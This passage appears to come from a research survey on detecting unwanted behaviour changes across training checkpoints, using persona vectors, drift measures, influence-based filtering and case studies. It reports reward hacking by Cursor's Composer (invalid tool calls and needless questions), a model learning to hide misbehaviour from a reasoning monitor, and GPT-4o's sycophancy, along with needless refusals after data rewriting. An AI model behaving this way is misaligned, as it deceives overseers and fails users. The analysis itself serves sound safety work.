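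OpenAI has published no test of the other methods on these models, so the last column of this table is inference.

| Method | Access needed | Work for each pair of versions | Likely result for the goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting words | Very many responses | Little, if the responses already exist | Finds the rise, and finds Nerdy if the analyst splits the count by prompt |
| Comparing paired responses | Permission to send prompts to both versions | About 1,000 prompts, and a language model to read every pair | Misses the word at ordinary rates, but may notice a more playful tone |
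| Comparing token scores | Scores for all possible next tokens | Both models process a sample of text | May find the word |
| Averaging activation differences | Activations | Both models process the start of 10,000 texts | Probably finds little after such broad training |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations | About 200 million tokens, including 200,000 new responses | May find a feature for playful style, without a link to goblins |

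The result for token scores is uncertain because making a rare word 2.75 times as likely raises its score by only about 1 (the natural logarithm of 2.75) relative to other tokens, and a large update may raise the scores of thousands of other tokens by more. A crosscoder takes much more compute than averaging activations. Averaging over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts requires each model to process 50,000 tokens, while the Delta-Crosscoder used about 4,000 times as many and covered only one layer.

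None of these comparisons would have directly identified the Nerdy reward. OpenAI found it by going back to rollouts and scores that it had kept. For a verbal tic, counting words takes little effort and is easy to check, so there is little reason to start with activations. An internal comparison is more useful for something like Gemma's assumption about its user, which could affect the model's advice without ever being stated.

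## Monitoring learning and using the results to improve responses

OpenAI found the goblins by comparing versions that people were already using. A developer can also test checkpoints during training and change the data or the rewards before a habit reaches users.

### Counting a behaviour at each checkpoint

The simplest thing to monitor is how often a behaviour occurs. The developer gives every checkpoint the same test questions, and a judge, usually another language model, counts the answers that show the behaviour. For the kettle chatbot, the test might contain 200 questions on which two help pages conflict, and the judge would count the answers that mention the conflict.

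A change in the number of bad answers may be due to chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, imagines a study in which the rate of harmful or deceptive answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after training. With 500 answers from each version, that is about two bad answers before and four or five after, and two runs of an unchanged model could easily differ by that much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise this large, the developer would need roughly 4,000 answers from each version. Kaplan therefore starts with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. The difference should be close to zero, and its spread shows how large a change must be to be distinguished from chance.

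In Kaplan's tests of two small open models, most of the noise came from the models' own variability, not the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. Rewording the same question helps less, because the answers tend to agree. Kaplan wrote 30 questions per trait, each in six wordings, and treated them as 30 independent questions, not 180.

An overall score can hide changes in individual traits. In a preliminary run that covered seven traits, two shifted clearly after harmful training while the overall score did not move. Scoring each trait separately avoids this problem but produces more false alarms. At Cursor's fastest pace, a developer would test about 34 checkpoints a week. With 20 behaviours and a 5% false alarm rate for each test, there would be about 34 false alarms a week. Each alarm therefore needs a second test on new questions before anybody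 acts on it.

### Drift in the words a model relies on

A model can keep giving the right answers while the words it relies on change. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracks this during fine-tuning. After every epoch, or full pass through the training data, the method scores each word in a fixed set of inputs by how strongly it affects the model's answer. The drift at epoch $t$ is

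$$D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\big[1 - \rho(E_t(x),\,E_{t-1}(x))\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of inputs, $E_t(x)$ contains the word scores for input $x$, and $\rho$ is their rank correlation. If the words keep the same order of importance from one epoch to the next, the drift is zero. The Reasoning Stabilization Point is the first epoch at which the average of that epoch's drift and the next one's is no higher than the median for the whole run.

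Dhayalkar trained two small classifiers for five epochs each to judge whether film reviews were positive and whether a passage answered a question. Every run stabilised at epoch 3, and accuracy rose by at most one percentage point after that.

However, the definition almost guarantees this result. Five epochs give four drift values, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If they fall steadily, the median is the average of $D_3$ and $D_4$, which is the average the rule checks at epoch 3. The average at epoch 2 is higher. Any five-epoch run with steadily falling drift will therefore stabilise at epoch 3, whatever the model has learned.

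Dhayalkar ran a second experiment to test whether the method could reveal a shortcut. He put a marker that gave away the answer at the start of 80% of the training examples. The marker's share of the total word score peaked around epoch 3, while accuracy on inputs without markers was still 84–90%. That accuracy was 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points lower than in the runs without the shortcut, but a developer with only one run couldn't make that comparison.

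The word scores exposed the shortcut only because Dhayalkar knew which word to check. The stabilisation point was epoch 3 with or without the marker. Dhayalkar leaves open whether these findings apply to larger models or to models that generate text. For the kettle chatbot, it would make more sense to measure at each checkpoint how much the answer depends on a page's date and how much on its position in the prompt.

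### How to make a persona vector

Some changes affect a model's general manner more than any one answer. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to track such traits inside a model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. To make a vector for sycophancy, researchers have the model answer the same questions under two kinds of instructions, one asking it to flatter and agree with the user and the other asking it not to. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that don't fit their instructions or don't make sense. They then average the activations at one layer over the remaining answers of each kind and subtract:

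$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

To measure the trait in a new response with average activations $h$, they project it onto the vector:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for flattering answers and (1, −1) for frank ones. The vector would be the difference, (4, 3), which has length 5. If the old checkpoint averages (2, 1) on ordinary questions, it scores (2 × 4 + 1 × 3)/5 = 2.2. If the new checkpoint averages (3, 2), it scores 3.6, so training has moved the model 1.4 units towards flattery.

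Researchers check a vector by adding it to the model's activations while the model writes. If the responses become more flattering, the vector affects flattery and isn't just correlated with it.

The quality of the vector depends on the answers used to build it. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* reports that its first vectors for toxicity and sycophancy performed poorly in later checks, partly because the model refused some requests and partly because the judge misclassified answers. Generating more answers and using a stronger judge solved both problems. The method also requires the model's activations, so, as *Nautilus Compass* (2026) points out, people who use Claude or Gemini through an app cannot use it.

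### How well a shift predicts behaviour

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 paper found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. A developer also needs to know how often an alarm at a particular checkpoint would be right.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects. They measured each checkpoint's shift along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy, and trained a small program to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its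 answers were misaligned. The test covered 468 checkpoints from four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, fine-tuned on data the program had not seen.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shift along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Shift along one persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the shift in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
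| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Seven numbers hold more information than one, but the choice of traits also mattered. A monitor that used seven unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

In a further test, the researchers trained each model on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. A large shift alone proved a poor sign of misalignment, because sensible answers also shifted the models a long way. For Llama, the shift was 72% as large as with dangerous answers, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment.

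The monitor rarely gave early warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm in four before the behaviour crossed the threshold, in 16 at the same checkpoint and in four afterwards. Its advantage is that it reduces testing, since the developer can read activations at every checkpoint and run the full behavioural tests only after an alarm.

The monitor also needs recalibrating. Without adjustment, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. After the researchers refitted it with data from that model, it missed 16.4%. It also failed on runs that started from an already misaligned model, and refitting did not make it reliable there. This is a serious problem for chatbots that developers update repeatedly, because each update starts from the result of the previous one. The study covered only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown how the monitor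 would perform in a reinforcement learning loop like Cursor's.

Internal readings are most useful when a change doesn't show in the model's answers. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on medical advice with different shares of harmful examples. The internal readings shifted steadily as the share rose. But with reasoning on, even when three-quarters of the examples were harmful, the model's answers were no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched off reasoning, the answers got steadily worse as the share rose. A developer who tested only the default setting would have approved a model that became less safe as soon as a customer turned off reasoning to save money.

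### Checking training data before using it

Researchers can also use persona vectors to flag data before training on it. They run the proposed responses through the current model and project the activations onto the vectors. If the responses score much higher for sycophancy than comparable ones, someone should review them first.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested how reliable such a warning is. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false statements with no harmful content, such as wrong answers to mathematics problems. As the answers became more wrong, the rate of misaligned responses to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The training data also scored higher for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, so the vectors gave a useful warning up to this point.

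They then taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events in two ways. One dataset came from a model told to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent description of a world where the false version was true. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, but both kinds scored about the same on every persona vector. The vectors detected that the data was false but did not predict how much harm it would do. Ordinary content filters were even less help, flagging at most 2.2% of any of these datasets.

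The harm tended to be greater when the model still strongly represented the true version of an event after learning to assert the false one. Across the 12 events, the strength of this representation correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. But researchers can measure it only after training, so they still need to test the finished checkpoint even if they checked the data beforehand.

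Internal directions can also help find the training examples behind a shift that has already happened. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) replaces the single test response in an influence function with a direction for the trait. A simpler version that only compares activations with the direction gave comparable results and was more than ten times as fast.

### Persona vectors during pre-training

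A vector from one version of a model is useful for the next only if traits carry over between updates. Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined this in OLMo-3-7B, using 17 checkpoints from pre-training. A model at that stage can't reliably follow an instruction to be evil or sycophantic, so they described a character called Alex who had the trait and asked what Alex would do.

Vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pre-training still changed the behaviour of the finished chatbot, after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. This suggests that post-training mostly adjusts how strongly a model shows traits it already represents. The traits developed at different speeds. The vector for evil was at full strength after about 12 billion tokens, whereas the vector for humour had barely begun to work by the end of pre-training.

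The directions also changed, mostly early on. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar, except that most of the earlier vectors for evil had almost no effect on its chat version.

An old vector is therefore a reasonable starting point for monitoring a new version. But even if adding it still pushes the model towards a trait, a given score may no longer correspond to the same amount of that trait. One vector also doesn't cover everything people call sycophancy. In OLMo 3, adding the sycophancy vector had less effect after preference optimization, yet Blank and colleagues found that the same stage made an OLMo 3 model much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. A developer worried about that should test for it directly.

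### Filtering and rewriting training examples

When a monitor shows an unwanted change, the developer can change what the model trains on. Hu and colleagues compute influence scores for one round of reinforcement learning at a time and use them in a training procedure called iterative influence-based filtering. In each round, the procedure drops some of the records with negative scores before the model trains on the rest.

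In games and simulated vehicles, filtering matched the performance of ordinary training in 20–67% fewer rounds. Dropping records at random made training worse, so the gain did not come just from using less data. Dropping every record with a negative score was often not the best choice. The published results drop whichever share of these records worked best for each task, so a developer who had to choose the share in advance might gain less.

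The researchers also used filtering to train a language model with 2.7 billion weights to write less toxic text. Filtering removed about half of the records, which halved the training time per round. The model also needed fewer than half as many rounds to overtake ordinary training, so training took about a quarter of the time overall.

Filtering can't correct a reward that favours the wrong thing, because whatever earns more reward is scored as helpful. With filtering, the kettle chatbot would probably learn its graders' preference for "30 days" faster.

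In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared removing influential supervised fine-tuning examples with rewriting them. They wanted models to decline questions that have no known answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They used influence functions to rank the training examples for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and selected 2.5% from each end of the ranking. They either deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight in training, or kept the questions and replaced the answers. Each time, they retrained the model from the same starting point.

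Deleting examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and did not reliably beat doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the examples made models decline more unanswerable questions when the new answers declined to respond, and fewer when the new answers were definite. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. A likely reason is that deleting an example leaves many similar ones in place, while rewriting it adds training in the opposite behavior.

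The researchers used OLMo2-7B to repeat the comparison on refusals of harmful requests. The table shows scores on one set of harmful requests and on XSTest, which they use to check for needless refusals. Higher scores are better on both.

| Change to the training data | Harmful requests | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Delete examples predicted to weaken refusal | 0.784 | 0.516 |
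| Double the weight of examples predicted to strengthen refusal | 0.779 | 0.536 |
| Rewrite random examples as refusals | 0.795 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite examples predicted to strengthen refusal, as refusals | 0.880 | 0.252 |

Rewriting was the only one of these changes that clearly improved the handling of harmful requests, but it halved the score on XSTest. Luo and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the chatbot refused too many harmless requests. However, the score on a second set of harmless requests rose from 0.644 to 0.764, so it is uncertain how much rewriting worsens this problem.

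For the kettle chatbot, the developer could find the examples that most affect how it handles conflicting sources and rewrite their answers to mention the conflict. If the chatbot improved, that would not prove the original answers had caused it to leave conflicts out, because the new answers would teach it to mention them whatever the cause. Deleting examples can also work, as it did when Xiao and Aranguri removed suspect preference pairs from OLMo 2's data, so a developer may have to try both.

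### Cursor's broken tool calls and needless questions

Sometimes the fault is in the rewards rather than the data. OpenAI responded to the goblins partly by removing a reward that favoured them. Cursor has had to repair its rewards while programmers were using its model, Composer. Jackson and colleagues describe two forms of reward hacking that Composer learned in the live training loop.

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, presumably because the call seemed to contain nothing worth learning. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since discarded examples never received a bad score.

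Suppose the model has a 20% chance of completing a difficult task, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. (Cursor has not published the real values.) An honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes attempts at such tasks less likely. Training leaves out broken calls, so it doesn't discourage them, and their share grows as the share of attempts shrinks. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, an honest attempt has the higher average reward.

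In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking worse than editing when the request was already clear. Jackson and colleagues write that the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply without a correction. They noticed the trend because they were tracking that share over time, and they changed the reward until the share stabilised.

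Another of Cursor's measures, the share of edits that users keep, could easily have hidden this problem. Suppose Composer edits the code in each of 100 tasks and users keep 80 of the edits. It then starts asking questions instead of editing in the 40 hardest tasks, and users keep 54 of the other 60 edits. The share of edits kept has risen from 80% to 90%, although 26 fewer tasks end with an edit that the user wanted. To detect this, a developer has to track how often the model edits as well as how often users keep its edits.

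Jackson and colleagues don't report how many users encountered either problem, how long the problems lasted or how well the fixes worked. The case is still useful because in both examples the explanation led directly to a specific change in the reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o after the pre-release tests looked good. According to the company, the update changed how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

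OpenAI thinks that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone rewarding flattery on purpose. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks have weight $w$ in the total, the frank answer leads by

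$$0.3(1-w) - 0.4w = 0.3 - 0.7w.$$

The frank answer wins as long as $w$ is below about 0.43. Above that, training favours flattery, even though neither signal has changed.

Before OpenAI released the update, its offline tests generally looked good, including most of those for behaviour, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company was researching related problems. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update.

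OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. After two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI decided on Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable and began rolling back the update on Monday.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish a training run without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal rather than the other changes. The company also saw memory make the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since Shapira and colleagues later found that many public reward models score agreeing with a mistaken user above correcting them.

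OpenAI failed to catch the problem, although a test in which the user objects to correct answers requires no access to activations and would take few resources to run on every candidate model. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models before release.

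### What monitoring can miss or spoil

A monitor detects only what its designers thought to measure. OpenAI accurately measured whether people liked GPT-4o but did not test for sycophancy. Adding a sycophancy test helps detect that problem, but not the next unexpected habit. This is a good reason to keep human testers who work without a checklist, and broad comparisons between versions that can reveal changes nobody predicted.

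Using a signal in training can also make it less informative. Kaplan recounts a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever another model detected signs of misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent, because hiding the misbehaviour avoided the penalty as well as stopping it would have. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look safe in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

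The same could happen if a developer penalised activations along a sycophancy vector. The score might fall because the model had become less sycophantic, or because it now represented sycophancy in another direction. It is safer to use the vector to find the problem, fix the data or reward that caused it, and judge the result with tests not used in training. Even then, a developer who tries many fixes and keeps whichever scores best on a test will gradually favour models that do well on that particular test.

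A more basic weakness of user approval is that people often react before they can judge an answer. The kettle customer may well click thumbs up when the chatbot tells her she has 30 days to return the kettle, then discover three weeks later that the shop won't take it back.

### Whether live users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues respond to some of these worries. They accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live use, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data and calculates rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get something done and will object if they don't get it, so each attempt to cheat in effect gives the company a bug report.

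This claim is most convincing when the user can see the failure. A programmer who asks for a working function and gets a broken tool call will notice at once. But the complaint still has to affect the reward, and Cursor's original rule discarded examples with broken tool calls. Jackson and colleagues credit their monitoring of the edit rate, not user complaints, with catching the needless questions. They also make their claim conditional on the reward capturing what users want, which it didn't do in either of their examples.

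The GPT-4o case partly supports the argument, because live use revealed within days what the offline tests had missed. But the small A/B test also involved live users, and its results favoured the update. The problem became clear only after the update went out to everyone and staff looked beyond the approval figures.

A developer could strengthen the argument by waiting for outcomes that users can judge better. The kettle shop could link each refused return to the conversation in which the customer asked about the time limit. The refusal would then count for more than the thumbs-up the customer gave "30 days" three weeks earlier. By then, however, a chatbot on a five-hour training cycle would be about 100 checkpoints further on.
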